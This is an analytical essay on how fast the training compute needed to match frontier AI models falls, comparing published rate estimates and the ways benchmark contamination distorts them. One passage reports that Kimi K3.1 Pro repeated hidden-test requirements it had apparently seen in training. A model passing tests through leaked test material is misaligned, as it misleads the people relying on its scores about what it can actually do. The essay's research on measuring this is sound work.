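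Practice quickly moved away from that rule, according to Epoch AI's data. Llama 3-70B, from April 2024, used 214 tokens per parameter, and Qwen2.5-32B, from September 2024, used 554. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, used 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter.

The extra training produces a model that takes less compute to run. Using Gemma 2 9B instead of Llama 2-70B to generate a trillion tokens would save about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a quarter of the compute used to train Gemma.

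The trend can make models smaller even if training compute stays the same. If a developer held training compute constant while *r* grew 3.1-fold each year, the parameter count would fall by a factor of √3.1, or about 1.8, each year.

### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, measure capability per parameter directly. They define a model's density as

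density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Calculating the effective parameters takes two fitted curves. For the first, the researchers trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 830 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They then fitted the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict the correct answers, to

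loss = *aN*<sup>−α</sup> + *bD*<sup>−β</sup>

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *a*, *b*, α and β are constants. Such small models score little better than chance on most benchmarks, so the second curve, which converts loss into a score, uses larger, well-trained models. To find a new model's density, the researchers convert its score back to a loss, set *D* to 1 trillion tokens, and solve the first equation for *N*.

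They applied this method to 29 open-weight models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 in 2024. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a roughly 12-fold increase per year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral 7B four months later with 35% of the parameters.

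This rate doesn't measure savings in training compute. If one of the reference models were trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, its loss would fall and its density would rise, even though the method hadn't improved and training took 15 times as much compute. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to larger and better training sets, and note that Llama 1 used 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 used 15 trillion. The density figure doesn't separate the effect of better data, which can save compute, from that of more data, which takes more compute to train on.

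Fixing *D* at 1 trillion tokens may also exaggerate the growth. However many parameters the reference model has, its loss can't fall below *bD*<sup>−β</sup>. As a new model's loss approaches that limit, its effective parameters increase toward infinity. With α = 0.3, halving the remaining distance to the limit multiplies effective parameters by ten. Models trained on far more than a trillion tokens are the most likely to get close to the limit.

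The doubling time also doesn't measure how soon a model with half as many parameters as the best model will match it, though Xiao and colleagues suggest it does. The models with record densities were small, and Llama 3.1-405B, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time, was not among the densest. The researchers acknowledge that contamination and training to the test could inflate the scores.

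The law seems to fail for factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open-weight models could recall. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. If density had doubled every 3.5 months here too, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points a year, or more than 1 point a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study attributes this to newer models using their parameters more efficiently for reasoning and language, but not for storing facts.

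A small model may therefore match an old frontier model on reasoning benchmarks while knowing much less. By the study's slope, a model with an eighth of the parameters would score about 13 points lower on factual recall, however recent it is. Anyone who plans to run a small model without a search engine should test its recall separately.

### Intelligence per watt

Another measure is the share of everyday questions a local model can handle. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested models on about a million queries, half of them real chat messages and nearly all the rest reasoning problems. The best local model's success rate rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025.

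These percentages only loosely measure how often a local model equals a frontier one. For chat messages, a local model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, which is itself open-weight. For the other questions, it succeeded if it answered correctly, whether or not a frontier model did.

"Local" also has a broader meaning here than in Epoch's study, covering any model with up to 20 billion active parameters, even if its total parameter count is much larger.

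| Year | Best local model in the study | Total parameters | Success rate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 23.2% | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1-8B | 8 billion | 48.7% | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 71.3% | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |

The 2025 model fits on an Apple computer with 128 GB of memory but not on an RTX 5090. The choice of Llama 3.1-8B for 2024 is also questionable. In Epoch's data, it scored 26% on GPQA Diamond, while Microsoft's Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, scored 57.5%. So the best local success rate at the end of 2024 was probably well above 48.7%.

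Training compute rose more than sixfold, according to Epoch AI's figures, while the success rate tripled. The improvement helps anyone who wants to answer questions with a model at home, but these models don't show that developers needed less training compute to achieve it. Some of the improvement also came from reasoning, which gpt-oss-120b does before answering and the two earlier models don't.

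The study's main metric, intelligence per watt, divides accuracy by the power the chip draws while answering. It rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. The metric doesn't include training, so a model trained for ten times as long would score higher if it then answered more questions correctly at the same power.

The success rates don't give a lag either, because they don't show when a frontier model first did as well. To find out, someone would have to run the frontier models of 2023 and 2024 on the same queries, with the same judge, and look for the first one to reach 71.3%.

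## Turning matched models into a yearly fall in required compute

Each matched pair has its own lag and its own compute ratio, which makes pairs hard to compare. A yearly rate puts them on the same footing and lets us estimate how long a saving of some other size would take. Suppose the least training compute that can produce a given capability level falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years it has fallen by a factor of *g*<sup>*t*</sup>, so a model can match the level with *R* times less compute once *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *R*. Taking logarithms gives

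*t* = log *R* / log *g*

The hard part is estimating *g*. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year. The table shows the results for both ends of that range and for 16×, a value in between.

| Yearly fall in required compute (*g*) | Time to match with a tenth of the compute | Time for required compute to halve | Fall over two years |
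|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 7.6 months | 9-fold |
| 16× | 10 months | 3.0 months | 256-fold |
| 60× | under 7 months | 2.0 months | 3,600-fold |

To keep a compute threshold covering the same capability, a regulator would have to lower it over two years by a factor of 9 at the slowest of these rates and by a factor of 3,600 at the fastest.

### Why one pair can't give the rate

Solving the formula for *g* gives *g* = *R*<sup>1/*t*</sup>, with *t* in years. Three of the pairs from Epoch AI's 2026 table give very different values of *g*.

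| Pair | Compute ratio | Lag (months) | Implied yearly fall | 90% range from compute errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | 6.4 | 21.5 | about 3× | 0.7× to 12× |
| Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 | 86 | 6.6 | about 3,000× | 2× to 6 million× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 | 8.3 | 3.1 | about 4,000× | 0.2× to nearly 100 million× |

The formula magnifies any error more when the lag is shorter. A lag of 3.1 months means raising the compute ratio to almost the fourth power. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet took half as much compute as Epoch estimates, the implied rate would be about 15 times lower. The same overestimate for GPT-4 would lower the rate for its pair by only a third, because that lag is nearly two years.

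In the 2025 paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues give an even more extreme case. They estimate that GPT-5 took around five times less training compute than Grok 4, which was released about a month earlier. Taken literally, that means required compute falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year.

Even when the lag is long, a difference in the models' scores can change the estimate. Correcting for DeepSeek-V3's higher score raises the first pair's compute ratio from 6.4 to about 41, and the implied fall in required compute from 3× to about 8× a year.

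A usable rate therefore has to come from many models released over several years. An essay from Epoch AI sorts the methods for estimating one into "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". The first is to pick a capability level and track the least compute used to reach it over time. The second is to fit an equation that relates capability, compute and time, and calculate the rate from it.

### The 3× estimate from pretraining data

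The best-known rate, about 3× a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected over 200 measurements of how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted the text in two standard collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank. They then fitted scaling laws, equations that predict performance from a model's size and training data, with an added term for progress over time.

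The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means required compute fell 2.8× a year, with a range of roughly 1.8× to 5.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still used this estimate, giving it as a range of 2× to 6× a year.

The estimate is dated because it stops in 2023. It covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reasoning and anything else developers add afterward. It is also less certain than it first appeared, with Epoch AI giving a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× after an update to the data. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption is false and could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

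*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) later used a different method, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and arrived at a similar estimate of about 3.5× a year. But the interval that Epoch lists for this estimate runs from 2× to 40×, so the agreement is weak support for any particular rate.

### Measuring the effect of compute first

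Leading models have improved while also using more compute, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better methods. Ho and colleagues dealt with this in 2025 by estimating the effect of compute separately. They assume that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability on the unrescaled version of the ECI, *F* is its training compute, *k* is the capability gained as compute grows, and *b* is the quality of the model's algorithms and data.

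The estimate of *k* comes from families of models that a developer trained in nearly the same way at different sizes. Within such a family, *b* should be about constant, so differences in capability come from compute. Three families had enough data, with four models each: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average *k* was 0.168.

With *k* fixed, each model's score and compute give its *b*. Among models that were at the capability frontier when they came out, leaving out known distilled models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. An increase of that size is worth as much as multiplying compute by

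exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so the headline rate is 6× a year.

That number depends heavily on *k*, which was estimated from only twelve models, all from Meta. The Llama 2 family has a *k* of 0.20, which gives a rate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 has a *k* of 0.12, which gives 20×. A lower *k* gives a faster rate because if extra compute does less for capability, better methods must account for more of the improvement. Including the statistical error within each family widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

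They also tried several variations:

| Method | Yearly fall in required compute |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, models at the capability frontier | 6× |
| Same method, models with the highest *b* so far | 9× |
| Distilled models included, and Qwen 2.5 added as a fourth family | 5× |
| *k* estimated from all models together | 2.7× to 3.5× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar scores | 2× to 400×, median about 10× |

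Estimating *k* from all models together biases the rate downward. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from better methods. The single regression has the same difficulty separating the two effects, yet it gives a much higher rate, which suggests that the data constrain the rate only weakly.

The direct comparison, which Ho and colleagues put in an appendix as a check, comes closest to measuring catch-up. They divided the capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they started with the earliest model whose compute they knew and looked for later models that used less compute than any before them. If at least three models qualified, they fitted a line. In the ten bands with enough data, the estimated fall in required compute ranged from 2× to 400× a year.

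The bands are rather wide for this purpose. At the average *k*, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to about a sixfold difference in compute. A later model near the bottom of a band could appear that much more efficient than one at the top only because it is less capable. Ho and colleagues consider the check unreliable and trust their main estimate slightly more.

### Scher's line through the least compute

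In December 2025, the researcher Aaron Scher used the direct comparison as his main method instead of as a check. The argument for doing so is that the 6× estimate also rests on little data, from three model families.

Scher took scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time, and compute estimates mostly from Epoch AI. Scher set thresholds every five points on the index and, for each one, kept the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any model before it. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of these models' compute over time gives the yearly fall in required compute. The analysis includes distilled models.

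| Index threshold | Models on the line | Period covered | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
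| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6× |

The median yearly fall in required compute is 16×. Scher also took a weighted average of the logarithms, choosing the weights by judgment and giving the top three thresholds no weight, and got 57× a year.

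The median is a better summary than the weighted average. The threshold at 45 points accounts for 30% of the weighted total, and removing it lowers the weighted average from 57× to about 25× but hardly changes the median.

The 20-point line is the most reliable because it has the most models, covers 28 months, and starts with GPT-4, whose score of 21.5 is close to the threshold. On this line, required compute falls 9× a year. Leaving out any one model gives a rate between 8× and 33×. GPT-4 also starts the lines at 5, 10 and 15 points, because weaker early models lacked either a score or a compute estimate. It scored far above the lowest thresholds, so those lines start too high and probably fall too fast.

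As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10²³, eleven times less, and scored higher. An elevenfold saving should take 7.1 months at 60× a year and 10.4 months at 16×, so the result fits the faster rate better. But this is only one pair, and Scher picked it partly because both models were unusually efficient. The newer model also generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the same index.

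### The dispute over Scher's result

One of several objections from readers of the analysis was that the high rates came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The line for the 45-point threshold starts with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with much less compute, and it is implausible that training methods improved that much in a week.

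Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The weighted average yearly fall in required compute dropped from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. With only Grok 3 removed, required compute at the 45-point threshold still fell about 3,000× a year. The critic then withdrew the claim that these two models were driving the results. The extreme rate at that threshold is probably due more to the short period its line covers, which is less than seven months.

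The critic is still right that a model is easier to match if its developer wasted compute, and that a single rate describes neither wasteful nor efficient developers well. The critic suggested reporting one rate for catching up with models such as Grok and Llama and another for GPT, Claude and Gemini. That would be more informative, but the data for the efficient leaders are missing. For example, OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly used less compute, so including it would make the line less steep, but the analysis can't include it without an estimate of its compute.

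The critic also took the spread of the results as a sign that the method is unreliable. When Scher used only models with "Confident" compute estimates, the rates ran from 1.2× to 19,000× a year. At 10 points, where the line has three models, leaving out one of them can change the rate from 70× to as low as 1.2× or as high as 10 million×. Scher replied that nobody should be confident in the exact number, but that most of the results are still well above 3×. The median for the "Confident" models alone was 13×, close to the 16× in the main analysis.

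Scher and the critic agreed that later models may score higher partly because their developers tuned them to benchmarks or because test questions leaked into their training data. Either would make the measured rate too high.

Scher scored reasoning models at their highest reasoning setting but counted only their training compute. The critic objected that training compute used to be a good stand-in for the total cost of a capability, but no longer is with reasoning models. Scher replied that the cost of running a model to get an answer is often small compared with what a malicious user could afford, and cited a study in which a model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic thought this cost would matter for the work that people currently pay models to do.

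Both are right for different uses, but the effect on the rate could be large. Suppose reasoning gives a one-time tenfold saving in training compute, about what Epoch AI found for early reasoning models on mathematics and science. Spread over 28 months, roughly the period covered by the lines at 15 and 20 points, that saving alone would look like a fall of 2.7× a year. If the later models on those lines benefited fully from reasoning, the falls without that saving would be about 4× and 3× a year, close to the old pretraining rate.

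Despite these objections, the critic agreed that catch-up is a lot faster than 3× a year. Scher's overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Scher also used this guess to make a forecast for September 2026.

### Why the lowest estimate is often a mistake

Every "lines on a graph" method picks the model with the least estimated compute at each level. Some models will be picked because their developers were efficient, and others because someone underestimated their compute. Overestimates rarely have any effect, since a model with too high an estimate doesn't set a new minimum. The exception is the first model on each line, which is included whatever its compute.

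This bias can be large. If ten models at the same capability level all took the same compute to train, and each has a "Likely" estimate (a factor of 10 either way) with independent errors, the lowest estimate will on average be about nine times too low. If the models came out over one year, the minimum would seem to fall about ninefold in that year with no real progress. With "Confident" estimates, the apparent fall would be about threefold.

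The bias per year shrinks as the period gets longer, because each additional model is less likely to set a new record by luck. With twenty such models over two years, "Likely" estimates would produce a false fall of about 3.7× a year instead of 9×. This is another reason to prefer long lines such as the one at 20 points.

Early versions of Scher's analysis found a rate of about 200× a year, mostly because of two small models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, whose compute figures in Epoch's database were wrong. Correcting the errors removed most of the effect. Anyone using this method should recalculate the compute of every model that sets a minimum, and check whether the rate stays similar when using the model with the second-lowest compute at each date.

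Benchmark scores have the same problem. A small model is more likely to reach a threshold with very little compute if it scored well by chance or if its developer trained it for the tests.

### A regression on 809 models

The effect of choosing the minimum is easy to see in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, where Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate both an average rate of progress and the fall in the minimum from the same 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of capability is the log-odds of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. They leave out reasoning models because they don't know how much compute those models use to answer.

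Their regression splits each score into four parts:

log-odds = effect of compute + effect of release period + effect of developer + remainder

The effect of the release period measures progress that all developers share. Between the first period (late 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), it added 0.69 to the log-odds. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79. Shared progress was therefore worth

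10<sup>0.69/0.79</sup> ≈ 7.5

times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so this works out to roughly 3.5× a year.

That yearly figure is less certain than it looks, because the estimated improvement wasn't steady. The estimated effect for the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, is slightly larger than for the last one. Taken literally, the regression implies an improvement of about 10× a year at first and none after that. More likely, it can't measure changes over such short periods accurately.

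The minimum compute fell much more. In January 2023, the least compute any major developer had used to reach a corrected score of 15% was 10<sup>23.1</sup> FLOP, for Google's Flan-UL2. By the end of the period, the minimum had fallen 50-fold, to 10<sup>21.4</sup> FLOP, for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold. The period lasted at most 26 months, so the minimum fell by at least 6× a year for major developers and at least 63× a year when small ones are included.

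The gap between 50 and 8,000 is a reason to be cautious about minimums, which pick out the most extreme cases whatever their cause. Adding small developers greatly increases the number of models that could set a record, including many that enthusiasts adapted from existing models. Even among models from the same developer, after accounting for compute and release period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much from their compute as those at the 10th percentile would have from 41 times more. Some of that spread reflects real skill, but some must come from errors in the compute figures or from training aimed at the test.

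Even the 50-fold fall overstates the reduction a developer could achieve without a larger model to start from. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down one of its own larger models and then training the result on the larger model's outputs. The total doesn't include the compute used to train that larger model.

According to the regression, about half of the 50-fold fall came from shared progress and half from the difference between Nvidia's methods and Google's. A follower who doesn't know the most efficient developer's methods may benefit from only the shared half.

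Mertens and colleagues found that more compute explains 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Better methods can still quickly reduce the minimum compute needed to reach old levels of capability while developers use ever more compute to reach new ones. But the 80% to 90% share may be too high. For models whose developers disclose little, the study uses a website's rough guesses of training compute, which put GPT-4.5 at 10<sup>27.6</sup> FLOP, about ten times Epoch AI's estimate. The researchers repeated the analysis without those models and still found that compute mattered most.

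### Similar rates, different processes

Several of the estimates above are close to 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that this agreement doesn't confirm the rate, because three well-known figures each describe something different. Byrnes calls the essay a quick attempt by a non-expert.

One estimate, from 2024, is that the required compute halves every eight months. Byrnes attributes most of this fall to two changes, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between parameters and data. Both save more compute in larger training runs, so the measured saving kept growing as developers scaled up, even without new inventions. The evidence comes from experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs at small scale and extrapolated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*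 (Tadepalli, 2026) puts their results at a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6, or about 9% a year, is independent of scale.

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a figure of about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that it counts some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips, lose efficiency because the chips have to communicate more, and then win it back with better software. The software lets the company use its new chips properly, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations needed.

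The last figure is a fall of about 3× a year in the compute needed to *run* a model of a given quality. Byrnes thinks this is right but attributes it mainly to distillation, since better frontier models are better teachers for small ones. One reader objected that distillation should give only a one-time gain. Byrnes answered that a better teacher lets a developer reach the same score with a smaller student, so the gain continues as long as the teachers improve.

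Byrnes estimates that changes to the core training method, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small public project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better training methods, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from better data. Only the training methods and the data reduce the number of operations, by a combined 40×, or 1.7× a year.

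Other readers thought Byrnes's estimate was too low. One listed many newer techniques that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, and someone who worked on those experiments confirmed that they cover only innovations up to mid-2023. Epoch AI also notes in its essay that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying them to a run of 10²³ FLOP means extrapolating by five powers of ten.

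Byrnes's argument matters less for measuring catch-up than it first appears. If a follower matches a frontier model with a tenth of the compute, the saving is real whether it came from a new design, better data or a good teacher model. But the source of the saving affects how long required compute will keep falling at the same rate. Gains that grow with scale may not help a follower training small models, and gains from distillation depend on access to a strong teacher model.

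Epoch AI's essay also notes that at a rate of 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. The two models' designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that, so much of it probably comes from better data, including synthetic data, and from savings that grow with scale. Compounding one year's rate over many years is therefore risky.

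### Which rate to use

The right rate depends on what someone wants to know, and some published rates measure things that have little to do with catch-up.

| Question | Suitable yearly rate |
|---|---|
| How soon can some developer match a recent frontier model with less training compute, using any available teacher? | about 10× to 20×, with a plausible range of at least 2× to 50× |
| What is the least compute that anyone, including small developers, will appear to have used? | 16× to 60×, partly because of errors and tuning to benchmarks |
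| How quickly do methods that most developers share reduce compute? | about 3× to 4× |
| How quickly did pretraining alone improve before 2023? | about 3× |
| How much do better methods add to progress at the frontier? | about 6×, with a range of 1× to 50× |
| How quickly does the compute needed to run a model fall? | about 3×, with a range of 1.5× to 7× |

The range for matching a frontier model combines Scher's guess with Epoch AI's. Anson Ho, who wrote the essay and led the 2024 and 2025 studies, puts the rate at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, counting all training compute. For a developer training a general-purpose model, the lower end of the central range seems more likely, because the most trustworthy of Scher's lines gives 9×, the median of the direct comparisons by Ho and colleagues is 10×, and the known biases in both methods mostly push the estimates up.

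With *R* = 10, a rate of 10× a year gives a lag of one year, and Ho's interval gives a lag of 7 to 40 months. A policy that depends on when the compute needed for a capability will fall below a threshold should work at both ends of that range, since current data can't rule out either end.

The rate for running models is the one to use for estimating how many copies of an AI system a given stock of chips can support. Tadepalli needs it to study whether AI systems could speed up AI research by themselves, and starts from an estimate of 3.2× a year based on the prices of open-weight models. Tadepalli pools this with three estimates from training and uses 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the study's main result, more than all its other inputs combined.

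## Checking for contamination and training to the test

A later model can reach a frontier model's score without being equally capable. Its developer may have trained it on the test questions, or on tasks chosen because they resemble the test. The match is then recorded too early, so the lag looks too short and the compute ratio too high. Frontier models' scores can be inflated too, so the error depends on how much more the later model's score is inflated.

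### How a score rises without equal ability

The simplest cause is contamination, which means that benchmark questions, or reworded copies of them, are in the training data. Many benchmarks are on public websites, which also supply much of developers' training text. A model that has seen an answer can repeat it. Developers often search their training data for long strings of words that also appear in a benchmark and delete the matches, but this search misses reworded copies.

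A developer can also train to the test without seeing the questions, for example by training the model on thousands of generated practice tasks in the benchmark's format. The model then gets better at tasks of that kind, but perhaps not at the wider range of work that the benchmark is meant to represent.

Developers can also inflate a score by training many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Suppose ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 70%, take a test of 500 questions. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about two points, so the best of the ten will score about 73% on average. The gain is smaller in practice, because versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions.

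### Why later and smaller models are more exposed

The original GPT-4 can't have memorized a benchmark that came out in 2024, but a model that matched it a year later could have. Few models are now too old to have seen a given benchmark. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the dates of 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model was recent enough to have seen the questions. Developers of later models also know which benchmarks customers and journalists pay attention to, and have had more time to prepare for them.

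Small models have further contamination risks. Their developers train them on far more text per parameter, which gives each leaked question more chances to appear in training. Developers also train many of them on a larger model's outputs, which can include test questions that the larger model memorized. And a developer that builds on someone else's pretrained model inherits any contamination from that model's training data.

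### GSM1k, a fresh copy of an old test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, 2024) measured this kind of inflation on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers had people write a new set in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept it private. If the two sets are equally hard, the drop in a model's score from GSM8K to GSM1k shows how much familiarity raised its GSM8K score.

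Most of the design was meant to make the new problems as hard as those in GSM8K. The writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

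They also checked whether the new problems were comparable to the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models trained only on data from before 2021 did about equally well on both sets.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's showed a drop at nearly every size, while the frontier models of the time showed almost none. Comparing a Phi model with a frontier model on GSM8K would therefore have made the lag look too short.

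Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the frontier models' scores dropped little or not at all. The developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The researchers lean toward the second reason, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

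A simple calculation shows why a leak helps a strong model less. If a model can solve a share *p* of the questions unaided and remembers the answers to a random share *q*, then

score = *p* + *q*(1 − *p*)

If *q* is 20%, a model that can solve half the questions scores 60% instead of 50%, while one that can solve 90% scores 92%. The weaker model also gains more in log-odds, 0.41 compared with 0.25.

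A model can do worse on new problems and still match a larger model. Phi-2 did 6% worse on the new problems but solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

### Evidence from 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) includes a similar test of recent open-weight models. It uses MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the software benchmark DeepSWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

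These drops are larger than the ones on GSM1k but harder to interpret. Altering a task can make it harder for every model. When Xiao and Cheng compared scores on original and reworded questions from HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, even models with no known contamination scored about 21 points lower on the reworded ones. The MaxxBench rerun covers only the two open-weight models, so it can't show whether closed models would have dropped less.

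One way to adjust for unequal difficulty is to compare models with people. Epoch AI tested models on the video game Slay the Spire and on its 2026 sequel, which the models know less about. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top players' estimated win rate also rises, from 85% to about 95%. In log-odds, Astra gained 0.97 and the players gained 1.21, so Astra's familiarity with the old game seems to have helped it only a little, if at all.

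There is more direct evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro has seen test material. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, grades answers with hidden tests. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in the task on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, so a few may be wrong.

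*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examines four base models, which have had only pretraining. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval's programming problems, 80% of GSM8K and 35% of a version of the science benchmark GPQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K and none of GPQA.

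The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original average | Average without credit for reproduced questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The new averages understate a model's ability if it could have solved some of the reproduced questions anyway. They also miss some contamination, because a reworded question or a different solution doesn't count as reproduced. ERNIE reproduced only 6% of HumanEval+, for instance, although that benchmark reuses HumanEval's problems. A low reproduction rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated.

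### The case that contamination matters little

Xiao and Cheng argue that contamination raises scores but rarely changes which model is ahead. They ranked 47 public models on the original and reworded questions of four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. If every model has seen a benchmark to about the same degree, all the scores rise together.

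They tested whether their method could detect contamination by applying it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One such model fell 17 places on GSM8K when the reworded questions replaced the originals. The method missed models trained on the reworded questions, but a third set, made up of newly written questions, exposed those models.

The 47 models are from the period of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not hold for models like ERNIE-5.5. Extra gains on the original questions also affect a ranking much less than an estimated lag. In 95% of cases, a model's extra gain was no more than 3.5 points, roughly the smallest effect the method could detect. If a gain of that size raised a model's score from 66.5% to 70%, the difference in log-odds would be 0.16. On a benchmark with an ECI slope of 1, that equals about three and a half months of frontier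 progress at the 2025 rate. Correcting for it would hardly change a ranking of 47 models but would nearly double an estimated lag of four months.

### Converting inflation into months

On a scale where the frontier moves at a steady speed, the correction is

true lag ≈ measured lag + (later model's inflation − frontier model's inflation) / frontier speed

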